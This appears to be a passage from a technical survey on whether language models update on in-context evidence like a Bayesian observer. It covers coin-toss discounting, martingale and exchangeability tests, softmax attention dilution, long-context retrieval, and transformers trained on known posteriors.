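Tversky (1990), an earlier report also called *Decision Under Conflict*, includes a draft of the article with a coin experiment. Sixteen Stanford students imagined a coin that, when spun, lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw samples of 3 to 33 spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. Three heads in three spins, six in nine and ten in seventeen all have three more heads than tails, so they all imply a probability of 0.77. The students' median answers were 0.85, 0.67 and 0.60. They were overconfident after the small, one-sided sample and underconfident after the two larger, mixed ones.

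The draft measures this by regressing the logarithm of the students' log-odds on the logarithms of a sample's strength (the surplus of heads divided by the number of spins) and its size (the number of spins). An ideal observer's log-odds are proportional to both, so both exponents should be one. The fitted exponents were 1.0 for strength and 0.17 for size. Ten times as many spins, with the same proportion of heads, made the students' log-odds only about 1.5 times as large. In the power law *N*<sup>1−α</sup>, this corresponds to an α of 0.83.

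The smallest language models show a similar pattern with summaries. A summary of 64 tosses should be worth eight times as much as a summary of eight. In a separate set of prompts using the expected-count question, the weight rose from 25 for eight tosses to 57 for 64 in Qwen3-8B, and from 21 to 72 in Gemma-3-12B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 71 for eight tosses and 52 for 64, with wide margins of error. All three models gave the small sample far too much weight. Under the next-toss question, their weights for the larger sample were only 11 to 19.

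The comparison is loose because the students judged which of two hypotheses was true, whereas the models' weights measure resistance to further evidence. It also does not hold for Qwen3.8-27B, which was too sensitive to the stated sample size. In that model, the weight of a summary rose from 14 to 205.

### An answer without a count

Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of the evidence behind a belief and instead gather information from the text again, through attention, each time they answer. Attention takes a weighted average of the tosses, which does not preserve how many there were. The weight of the belief would then depend on what the model recovers from the text each time, which would explain why the layout and the question matter so much.

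In one test, the researchers let Llama-3.1-8B process 64 tosses as usual but prevented every position after the record from attending to the first 48. The last sixteen tosses remained visible, and the model had processed them with the earlier ones in view, so they could have carried a running total. If they did, the model made little use of it. The influence of the record's proportion on the current prediction fell to 34% of its previous value, and the weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, below the 6.6 for a normal record of sixteen tosses.

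Content and weight fell together, so the test does not rule out that the model stores weight separately somewhere else. Li and colleagues looked for such a store in Qwen3.8-27B by copying the internal activations at the end of a 64-toss record into the end of an 8-toss record. The short record was still worth about 2 observations, compared with 21 for the long one. Adding the average difference between the activations of long and short records did not increase the short record's weight either. These tests make it unlikely that the end of the record holds a count that can be copied to another record, but they could have missed a count spread over many positions.

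Steering can give a model a belief that no text supports. The researchers took records of sixteen tosses and added a vector once to the activations at the last few positions, which shifted the next-token prediction as if the proportion of heads had changed. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the shift was usually about as large as the difference in prediction between real records with 25% and 75% heads. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, while real records kept 42% and 43% of their influence.

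Distance alone did not undo the steering. When a passage about a town library replaced the new tosses, the steered prediction did not change in Qwen3-8B and moved even further in Llama. Bigelow and colleagues had described steering as adding a constant to the log-odds that evidence does not remove, but they applied their vector throughout the text. When Li and colleagues also applied the vector at every position, Llama's log-odds showed a constant offset too.

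The results for Qwen3.8-27B count against the proposed explanation. After sixteen new tosses, the model retained 34 to 61% of the shift in belief produced by steering, which had no text behind it, but only 29% of the shift produced by a real record of tosses. Three quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to all the earlier text, which may help a belief persist. However, the model is also newer than the other two, and the researchers could not run the same test on a purely attention-based model of its size because none had a suitable readout.

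### What written reasoning changes

If the missing count causes the error, writing the count down should reduce it. Li and colleagues let three models reason before answering the next-toss question. Without reasoning, 64 observations were worth 17 to 30 when presented as a record and 16 to 107 when presented as a summary. With reasoning, 64 observations were worth 58 to 67 in either form, and 16 observations were worth 15 or 16.

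In 94 to 99% of the reasoning texts, the model added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total. This produced the improvement because it gave each old toss the same influence as each new one.

The models often miscounted long records and based their answers on the wrong counts. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount made a difference to the answer, Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched the count it had written. Such errors make individual answers less accurate but barely affect the weight, because the model usually still gets the number of tosses about right. Counting also makes answers longer. A typical answer about a 64-toss record took between about 1,900 and 11,000 tokens, depending on the model, more than twice as many as an answer about its summary.

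This result fits the idea that the models lack a count when they answer directly, but it is not a strong test of that idea, because any model that can add would do well after writing down both totals, whatever it had stored internally.

In a stricter test, Li and colleagues derived seven predictions from the three smallest models and recorded them before running the next three. Of the 21 checks, eight succeeded, six failed, and seven could not be made because a readout was unusable. The two predictions that the weight depends on the question and on the form of the evidence succeeded in five of six checks. The predictions about specific patterns, such as a summary's weight growing more slowly than its count, succeeded in three of eight. Measurements from one model are therefore a poor guide to the size or direction of the error in another.

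### Proprietary models and the limits of a coin task

Three proprietary models came much closer to the ideal observer. Li and colleagues could read these only through their replies, under both questions:

| Model | 64 observations as a record | 64 observations as a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 67 to 72 | 39 to 49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 58 to 59 | 59 to 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 66 | 66 |

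Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off. It reasoned on 98% of the prompts, though at a median length of only 156 tokens, so its result belongs with those for written reasoning. The researchers switched reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini, but Gemini still reasoned on 5% of prompts. In the same format, the open model Qwen3-235B gave records a weight of 16 to 18 and summaries a weight of 44 to 103. So not all language models that answer without visible reasoning give records a low weight. We cannot tell from GPT-6 Sol's and Gemini's replies whether they keep a count or calculate one without showing it.

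These measurements are possible in the coin task because the numbers of heads and tosses contain all the relevant evidence. Most evidence in a prompt cannot be reduced to counts like these. For example, when the belief came from a source's report, the models still gave different answers after reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the report and answered from the new tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B mostly either averaged the report and the tosses according to the source's accuracy or used the tosses alone. The reports were weighted as 3 to 9 observations, but these weights reflect each model's choice of rule as much as its handling of evidence.

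## Consistency tests that need no known prior

Most of the methods so far compare a model with an ideal observer whose prior researchers had to assume or elicit. Other tests avoid this by checking properties that every Bayesian learner has, whatever its prior. These tests apply to *exchangeable* data, whose probability does not depend on the order of the observations. Tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias are exchangeable. For example, two heads and a tail are equally probable in any order.

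A learner's predictions are exchangeable if they make every order of a sequence equally probable. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for an endless sequence, then (under mild conditions) the learner predicts as if it had a prior over some hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias, and updated it by Bayes' theorem. Researchers can therefore look for signs of such a prior without knowing what it is.

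### Three properties of a Bayesian learner

The simplest property is that order does not matter. The same tosses in a different order lead to the same prediction.

The *martingale property* is that a learner's expected next prediction equals its current one. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, an ideal observer with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 71/102 = 0.696. Another head would raise this to 72/103 and a tail would lower it to 71/103. Weighting the two by the observer's own probabilities gives

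$$\frac{71}{102}\cdot\frac{72}{103}+\frac{31}{102}\cdot\frac{71}{103}=\frac{71}{102}$$

A learner that expected its prediction to rise would have reason to raise it already. The learner therefore gives the next toss and the fiftieth toss from now the same probability of heads.

Finally, uncertainty about the hidden quantity shrinks, on average, as data accumulate. If the prior is uniform and the predicted probability of heads after *n* tosses is *p*, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 3). If half the tosses are heads, the standard deviation is 0.069 after 50 tosses and 0.035 after 200. Most other priors give nearly the same figures after many tosses.

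### Letting the model continue the data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced tests of this kind for language models. Its motivating example is a drug trial with results for 50 of 100 patients. To decide whether to continue the trial, a company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 results, one at a time, and repeats this many times. The invented results contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's prediction for any patient.

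The experiments do the same with simpler data. A prompt describes independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and lists *n* outcomes. The model then generates *m* more tosses one at a time, and each is added to the prompt before the next is generated. Falck and colleagues collected 200 such continuations for each setting. The test is invalid if the model can distinguish its own output from the data. GPT-4's interface labels the two differently, so they moved each generated toss into the user's part of the prompt before requesting another.

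They calculated three statistics. For *J* continuations, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, the first is

$$T_1=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left(z^{(j)}_{n+i}-z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\right)$$

The first, *T*<sub>1</sub>, is the share of heads in the first half of the continuations minus the share in the second half, which should be close to zero. The second, *T*<sub>2</sub>, measures whether a generated toss predicts the next toss better than it predicts one several places later. A model that briefly copies its last outcome would fail this check even if its overall share of heads stayed constant. For the third, *T*<sub>3</sub>, Falck and colleagues took the interquartile range of the share of heads across continuations, because a model that is unsure of the bias should produce some continuations with many heads and some with few.

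They compared *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> with the range of values that an ideal observer would produce by chance. Calculating that range requires a prior, but the choice of prior has little effect. In one setting, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours a low bias changed the limits of the range by about 0.0001.

The six models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With coins, most passed when the continuation was half as long as the record, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more common when the continuation was twice as long. At ten times the length, which the researchers tried only on the open models, the share of heads kept rising.

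The second experiment used numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When the mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of 0.71, which is too low. An ideal observer's would exceed 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread of the data. In the third experiment, the prompt listed whether each patient had a fever and whether they had an invented disease. This experiment tested only GPT models, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the ideal observer.

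Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. But the failures on long continuations are weak evidence about how the models weigh data, because generation errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each toss, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a hundred tosses. The failures on short continuations, and the variance below 1, are harder to explain this way.

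The uncertainty statistic has more to do with discounting. As the record grew, the spread of the continuations from Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than the ideal observer's. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the ideal. Falck and colleagues also plotted learners that give every observation a fixed fraction of its full weight. Their posterior is wider but narrows at the normal rate, so this kind of discounting would not explain the slower fall. A strong prior would not explain GPT-3.5's results either, since GPT-3.5's spread was too small for short records and too large for long ones.

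GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models, generally did worst. Training the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences with random biases improved its results, but the model still failed some checks.

### Sensitivity to order

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, attribute the violations to the order of the examples. Transformers use *positional encodings*, which mark each token's place in the text, so the same examples in a different order can produce a different prediction. In this account, a model's predictions are close to Bayesian when averaged over all orders but not in any single order.

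The paper's first version supports this with GPT-3. The researchers used balanced sequences of 10 to 198 tosses and measured how much the log-probability of a toss changed when the prompt contained one more earlier toss. They treat this change as a violation of the martingale property. But that property only requires the *expected* change to be zero, and an ideal observer also changes its prediction after every toss, by about 1/*n* on this scale after *n* tosses. Taken at face value, their fitted curve gives a change of about 0.004 after 100 tosses, compared with the ideal observer's 0.01, which would if anything suggest too little updating.

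The same version reports that GPT-3 came within 1% of the best possible compression after twenty examples. On balanced sequences like those in the main experiment, a model that always predicted 0.5 would achieve the best possible compression.

A revised version has a sounder basis. It compares the ideal observer's prediction *b* with the model's prediction *q<sub>g</sub>* when the examples appear in order *g*, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Averaged over orders, the divergence splits into two parts:

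$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_g)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J$$

Here *q̄* is the model's average prediction, and *J* is the extra loss from variation between orders, which is never negative. Suppose the ideal prediction is 0.70, and a model predicts 0.65 in one order and 0.55 in another. Its average divergence is 0.026. The averaged prediction, 0.60, has a divergence of 0.022, so averaging removes less than a fifth of the error. The rest remains because the predictions are too close to 0.5 in both orders, which averaging over orders can't correct.

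Chlon and colleagues tested averaging over orders in two newer models that answered questions from supplied evidence. It lowered the loss by 0.104 per token in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.0098 in Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions made from mathematics problems, the loss fell from 1.54 with one order to 1.49 with eight, while accuracy stayed at about 43%. Order clearly affects these predictions, but the gains do not establish that the averaged predictions are close to Bayesian.

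The evidence that positional encodings cause the effect is stronger. Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, without changing the weights, and this cut the variance between orders about 21-fold. They also trained small transformers on coin tosses, with different encodings and with none, and again traced the order effect to the encoding. This second result follows partly from the design, because the network without an encoding pooled its inputs in a way that ignores order. In an ordinary language model, each token can attend only to earlier ones, which can make order matter even without an encoding.

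### Repeated answers to one question

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the martingale test from coins to multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B were told to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, and the probability of each option was recorded at every step. In Llama, the average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the early drift disappeared when the prompt included five answers that the model had generated separately.

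Kim and colleagues interpret the drift as a warm-up period before the model reaches a coherent belief, but it could also be a reaction to an odd instruction. On a test of common sense, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered normally and 50% when the researchers used the repeated answers without the five added ones. Steadier beliefs were also not always better calibrated. With the five added answers, accuracy on that test returned to 78%, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.13 to 0.20.

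*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) also applies the martingale test to transformers that choose between options with uncertain rewards. The paper generates many continuations of one fixed history and checks whether the average change in each option's probability is zero. In their version of the test, Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed tosses for each continuation, so opposite drifts from different orders could cancel out.

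### Which test detects which discount

Some severe discounts pass all of these tests. Consider the coin of unknown bias and a learner with a uniform prior that counts every toss at half weight. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, it predicts

$$\frac{k/2+1}{n/2+2}=\frac{k+2}{n+4}$$

This is exactly what an ideal observer would predict if its prior were worth four tosses instead of two. A learner that counts every toss twice also passes, because it matches an ideal observer whose prior is worth one toss. Even a learner that ignores the tosses and always predicts 0.5 passes the order and martingale tests, because it matches an observer who is certain that the coin is fair. The share of heads in its continuations also varies less as they get longer, because longer samples vary less. If the continuations were half as long as the record, their spread would be only about 18% below that of an ideal observer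 with a uniform prior and an evenly split record.

Discounting is slightly easier to detect in the two-hypothesis task, because the biases are fixed at 60% and 40%. If a learner that gives evidence half weight is 90% sure of the heads-biased coin, its expected belief after one more toss is 90.14%. The learner still uses the two biases to predict the toss, but it updates as if the coins were more alike.

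Discounting the total by count is almost as hard to detect. With α = 0.5 in the power law, 70 heads in 100 tosses count as 7 in 10, and the prediction is 8/12 = 0.667. An ideal observer with a prior worth 20 tosses would predict the same, but after 400 tosses the prior would have to be worth 40 to match the learner. This slow growth is the learner's only inconsistency, and it makes the expected next prediction drift by about 0.0001. Over 200 generated tosses, the drift would produce a *T*<sub>1</sub> of about 0.005. With 200 continuations, chance alone produces differences of that size, so the learner would usually pass, even though its prediction is 0.03 below the 0.696 of an ideal observer with the same uniform prior.

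Forgetting produces the opposite pattern. Take an average that keeps a share φ of its old value at each toss:

$$p_{n+1}=\varphi\,p_n+(1-\varphi)\,x_{n+1}$$

The learner expects the next outcome *x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> to equal *p<sub>n</sub>* on average, so its expected next prediction is *p<sub>n</sub>* for any φ. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) use this rule in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* as an example of a learner that has the martingale property but whose predictions are not exchangeable. Order matters because late tosses count more than early ones, as with the forgetting filter. A lemma in the first version of Chlon and colleagues' paper equates the martingale property with insensitivity to order. This rule is a counterexample, and so is discounting by count, which ignores order but lacks the martingale property.

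The forgetful average also gets uncertainty wrong. Suppose it currently predicts heads with probability 0.5 and generates continuations half as long as the record. The share of heads in these continuations has a standard deviation of 0.16 after a record of either 50 or 100 tosses, while the ideal observer's falls from 0.12 to 0.09. After 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.30 for the forgetful average and 0.03 for the ideal observer. A chance run of heads raises the forgetful average's prediction, which makes more heads likely, and the older tosses that would have pulled its prediction back have lost their weight. If the forgetful average generated tosses forever, it would end up producing only heads or only tails.

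For the coin of unknown bias, the results are:

| Learner | Expected next prediction | Same tosses in a different order | Spread of continuations as the record grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Unchanged | Same prediction | Shrinks |
| Every toss at half weight | Unchanged | Same prediction | Shrinks |
| Every toss loses weight as the record grows (*N* tosses count as √*N*) | Drifts by about 0.0001 after 70 heads in 100 | Same prediction | Shrinks |
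| Later tosses add less, and each keeps its weight (*N* tosses count as √*N*) | Unchanged | Early tosses count more | Shrinks |
| Old evidence keeps 95% of its weight per toss | Unchanged | Late tosses count more | Stops shrinking |

The martingale result for forgetting depends on how the learner treats its prior. If the prior's two imaginary tosses keep their full weight while the real tosses lose theirs, as in Zhang and colleagues' filter, the prediction drifts towards 0.5. With φ = 0.95 and a prediction of 0.7, it drifts by about 0.0009 per toss, which adds up over a long continuation.

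A failed test does not show that a model gives evidence too little weight. The steady rise in heads that Falck and colleagues found could come from a preference for one symbol. Sensitivity to order can mean that early tosses count too much or that late ones do, and neither determines how much weight the evidence gets in total. An observer who correctly expects the coin to change now and then would also fail the tests for order and the martingale property.

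*Martingale Score* (2025) also measures the direction of a model's departure from Bayesian updating, by regressing the change in its belief during reasoning on the belief it started with. For a Bayesian learner, the slope should be zero. The paper interprets a positive slope, where high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, as entrenchment. But a model could also produce a positive slope by under-reacting to evidence at first and then correcting itself. If the evidence supports probabilities of 80% and 20% for two claims, and the model starts at 65% and 35%, reasoning its way to the right answers raises the first belief by 15 points and lowers the second by 15, which gives a positive slope even though the reasoning removed the discount.

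## Attention as an explanation

One simple explanation for under-weighted evidence is that the model spreads its attention too thinly. The arithmetic supports this when one fact sits in a long text, but the explanation works less well for a growing record of evidence, because the added tokens are evidence too.

### How softmax divides attention

At each position, a transformer compares a *query* vector, calculated from the current token, with a *key* vector for every token so far. Each comparison gives a score *s*. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of a further set of vectors, the *values* *v*:

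$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

The attention weights sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Each layer has several *heads*, which compute attention in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

Suppose that one relevant token scores 5 points higher than all the others. Since *e*<sup>5</sup> is 148, it has as much weight as 148 other tokens. Among 100 tokens its share is 148/(148 + 99) = 0.60, but among 10,000 it is 148/(148 + 9,999) = 0.015. This fall is *attention dilution*. To hold a share *a* among *n* tokens, the relevant token needs a score advantage of

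$$\log(n-1)+\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

which grows with the logarithm of the length. Keeping the share at 0.60 among 10,000 tokens takes an advantage of 9.6. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that softmax attention always disperses as the text grows if the scores stay within a fixed range.

How fast the relevant token's share of attention falls depends on how the other tokens score. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, show that if *m* other tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, its share is at most 1/(1 + *m* *e*<sup>−Δ</sup>). With a hundred other tokens, its share is less than 1% if they match its score, but can be up to 60% if they score 5 points lower.

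### When every added token is evidence

In a record of coin tosses, each toss's share falls as the record grows, but the total share of the tosses does not. A constructed example shows that the fall can be exactly right. Suppose a head gives every toss the same score, with a value of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It also attends to a fixed starting token with value *m*<sub>0</sub>, whose score is higher by log *w*<sub>0</sub>, so that it weighs as much as *w*<sub>0</sub> tosses. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the head's output is

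$$\frac{k+w_0m_0}{n+w_0}$$

This is the ideal observer's prediction for a coin of unknown bias, given a prior with strength *w*<sub>0</sub> and mean *m*<sub>0</sub>. With *w*<sub>0</sub> = 2 and *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/2, it becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Each toss correctly has a smaller share as tosses accumulate, 1/12 after ten and 1/102 after a hundred, even as their total share rises from 0.83 to 0.98.

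Irrelevant text distorts this estimate, but less as the number of tosses grows. Suppose the prompt also contains 100 unrelated tokens that each get the same attention score as a toss and have an average value of 0.5. They act like a prior that is too strong by 100 tosses, which lowers the prediction after 48 heads in 64 tosses from 0.74 to 0.60. After 480 heads in 640 tosses, they lower it only from 0.75 to 0.72. Under Bigelow and colleagues' power law, by contrast, the discount becomes more severe with every example.

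Attention can also produce forgetting. Some transformers use a scheme called ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the token's distance from the current position. If the penalty is 0.05 per toss and the scores are otherwise equal, a toss that is *j* steps old has *e*<sup>−0.05*j*</sup> times the weight of the latest one, which is a forgetting factor of about 0.95. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models encode position differently, so this calculation does not explain the factors that researchers fitted to them, but it shows that a fixed preference for nearby tokens would be enough to produce forgetting.

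When a prompt contains many worked examples, the model may pay too little attention to the question. Ahmed, Wenbo and Liu (2025) point out in *MateICL* that as examples accumulate, their total attention weight rises and the question's falls. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 up to nine blocks of examples, which it processed separately before answering. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks fell from 70.8% with three blocks to 66.2% with nine. When they raised the question's weight, accuracy with nine blocks was 72.1%. Accuracy does not measure how much the examples influenced the answers, but these results are consistent with the model having too little attention left for the question.

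### When the answer needs a sum

Estimating the unknown bias of a coin suits attention because the answer is an average, whereas deciding between two fixed hypotheses requires a sum. If the coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, six heads in ten tosses give log-odds of 0.81 for the heads-biased coin, a probability of 0.69. Sixty heads in a hundred give log-odds of 8.11, which is near certainty. The average is 0.6 in both cases, so a model that had only the average could not distinguish the two records.

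*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) states that "attention does not count; it averages". *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves this for an extreme case. A transformer represents the strings "10" and "1100" identically if it has no information about position and every token can attend to every other.

In a second constructed example, a starting token can restore the count. Each toss of heads has a value of +1, each toss of tails −1 and the starting token 0, all with equal scores. The output is the surplus of heads divided by *n* + 1. The starting token's weight is 1/(*n* + 1), which the attention head can pass on through another component of the value vectors. Dividing the first number by the second gives the surplus. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, that is 0.198/0.0099 = 20, and multiplying by 0.405 gives the correct log-odds. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) proves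 that a transformer can calculate both kinds of fraction.

The hard part is the division, which attention cannot do. The *feed-forward* layers, which process each position separately, have to do it instead. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) analyses a similar method of counting and finds that the layer that inverts the fraction must grow in proportion to *n*. Long records are also harder to count because each extra toss changes the starting token's weight less. Going from 10 tosses to 11 changes it by 0.008, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 changes it by a millionth.

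Suppose that a feed-forward layer inverted the fraction accurately up to about 50 tosses and then levelled off. A record of 1,000 tosses would count as 50, and the log-odds would flatten much as they do under a power law. This seems a more plausible explanation of how attention could lead models to under-weight evidence than the dilution of individual tosses. It would also fit Li and colleagues' proposal that models answer without a stored count. Researchers could test it by giving the same model the same records and asking it both to choose between two hypotheses and to estimate the bias. The error should be large for the choice and small for the estimate.

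Transformers can also obtain a count in other ways, such as from information about position. *What Softmax Throws Away* (2026) proposes changing the attention mechanism itself. In its "mass-aware" attention, the size of the output can vary with the input instead of being fixed by the average. Whether this helps depends on the rest of the network, because a layer that rescales its inputs to a standard size can remove that variation.

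### Finding one fact in a long text

Most experiments on dilution test whether a model can find a single item. Bansal and colleagues put one bug in a large body of code, or one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions, and lengthened the text around it. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, up to 10,000 lines of code and up to 500 transactions. Accuracy dropped sharply as the text grew. Reasoning in writing helped with short texts but hardly at all with long ones. They explain this with a bound: a token that the model generates can carry no more of the missing fact than the attention it gave to that fact. (Counting a coin record in writing probably escapes this limit, since each step only has to find the next toss.)

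The added lines in these tests were also code or transactions, so the text became more confusing as well as longer. Liu (2026) separates the effects of length and confusion in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for that code. The surrounding text is either neutral filler or more statements of the same form, some of which give a different code for the river. The experiment covers five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

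Neutral text barely reduced accuracy in four of the five models, though OLMo-2-1B did lose some. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 11 to 21% with competing statements at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. This loss came mainly from statements that gave the river a different code, since the number of statements about other things explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

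Liu also measured the share of the final token's attention that went to the correct statement, using the eight heads that attended to that statement most in a short prompt. Across 126,473 trials with up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8%. Dilution by competitors predicts this, but Liu did not alter the attention, so the result does not establish that the lost attention caused the errors. In prompts without a conflicting code, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation.

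Much of the loss is also not a failure. If two equally credible statements give the river different codes, an ideal observer should give each a probability of one half, even though the experimenter counts only one as correct. With *r* rivals, the log-probability of the "correct" code has to fall by at least log(*r* + 1) on average. The measured losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens were about twice that:

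| Rival codes for the same item | Loss of an ideal observer | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival statements, so an ideal observer would have a loss of 3.9. The median measured loss was 4.8, which suggests that the model favoured some of the statements over others without a good reason. This is a different error from giving all the evidence too little weight.

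Dilution is clearest in very long prompts. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document in its prompt that best answers a search query. The model succeeded on 95.8% of queries with 500 documents in the prompt, but on only 0.2% with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, so material from other documents had replaced material from the right one. Competition also contributed, because the researchers had chosen most of the other documents for their resemblance to a right answer. In addition, the training prompts had contained only 256 documents.

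### What the repairs fix

A relevant token needs a score advantage that grows with log *n*, so one fix is to multiply all scores by a number proportional to log *n*. Gollapudi and colleagues found that this raised the success rate with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Limiting the later layers to the 256 most promising documents gave 18.8%, and combining the two methods gave about 20%, as good as a conventional search model of the same size. These rates are still far below the 95.8% achieved with 500 documents, but the search model also did worse with 10,000, so part of the drop reflects a harder task. Even with rescaled scores, the right document received only 1.9% of the attention in that layer.

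Bansal and colleagues adjusted the part of the model that produces attention queries by training it for a few steps on the prompt itself. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average scores on parts of two long-text benchmarks by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points.

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens always get some attention. Vasylenko and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that can give a weight of zero. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their model answered 95.3% of questions correctly on a simple recall task with 65,000 tokens.

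None of this shows that the repairs would make a model weigh a long record correctly. Sharper attention helps when only one item matters, but when every toss matters equally, giving a toss zero weight discards evidence. Vasylenko and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed version of their function may ignore too much when many tokens are relevant. Rescaling has a similar drawback because it magnifies arbitrary differences between scores. If one toss scores 0.1 higher than another for no good reason, it normally gets 1.1 times the weight, but it gets 2.5 times the weight when the scores are multiplied by log 10,000.

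### Attention in the coin and die tasks

One theory holds that attention itself performs Bayesian inference. An ideal observer predicts by averaging over hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Attention also takes a weighted average, and *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) argues that softmax attention approximates Bayesian averaging in long sequences. The likeness is partly superficial, because attention weights apply to tokens rather than hypotheses. Two studies directly compare attention with how well models update, and they seem to disagree.

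Gupta and colleagues tested whether attention affects updating in practice. They used sequences of 100 coin tosses in which the middle stretch came from one coin and the outer stretches from another. They compared the total attention on each coin's tosses with how far the model's estimate lay from the centre of the ideal posterior. The correlations were 0.02 and −0.03, which are indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the amount of attention has little effect on updating.

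In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang and colleagues followed Llama-3.1-8B through 100 rolls of a die. At each step, they measured the final layer's total attention to past rolls and the divergence between the model's prediction and that of its best-fitting filter. The correlation between the two was −0.85, so more attention went with a smaller divergence. They call attention a "primary modulator" of inference quality, but the paper's list of contributions describes that quality as "decoupled" from the amount of attention.

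The large correlation comes from one model on one task, and position in the sequence could produce it. The head in the first constructed example gives the tosses a total weight of 1 − *w*<sub>0</sub>/(*n* + *w*<sub>0</sub>), which rises with every toss. Any error that shrank in proportion to 1/(*n* + *w*<sub>0</sub>) would have a correlation of exactly −1 with that weight, whatever its cause. Models often start with a poor prior and improve as outcomes accumulate. Comparing many sequences at the same step would remove the effect of position.

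The zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears. The constructed head produces its estimate using attention alone, yet Gupta and colleagues would have found no correlation if they had tested it, because the estimate is equally good whether the middle stretch contains 20 tosses or 80. A correlation near zero shows that variation in attention did not cause variation in accuracy, but the model may still have needed attention to make its estimates.

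When Li and colleagues blocked attention to most of a record of tosses, the record lost about two thirds of its influence, so attention carries the evidence. However, they did not test whether spreading attention over more tosses reduces their combined weight.

### Transformers trained on a known posterior

Agarwal and colleagues call their puzzles with a known posterior *Bayesian wind tunnels*. Each puzzle has far too many possible cases for a network to memorise. Besides the matching puzzle, they used a hidden Markov model whose current state the network had to infer from noisy symbols. Each sequence had new probabilities, which the network received at the start.

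With 20 symbols, the length used in training, the uncertainty of a transformer with 2.7 million parameters differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. The error grew to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50, almost 400 times larger than at 20 but still small. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a version without attention in its top two layers, the error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols and 1.79 at 50. Attention therefore helped the network keep updating correctly on sequences longer than those used in training. In the matching puzzle, linear probes suggested that attention mainly moved information to where the network needed it, while the feed-forward layers did most of the numerical updating.

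Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state forward instead of using attention, had about half the error of a comparable transformer on the hidden Markov task.

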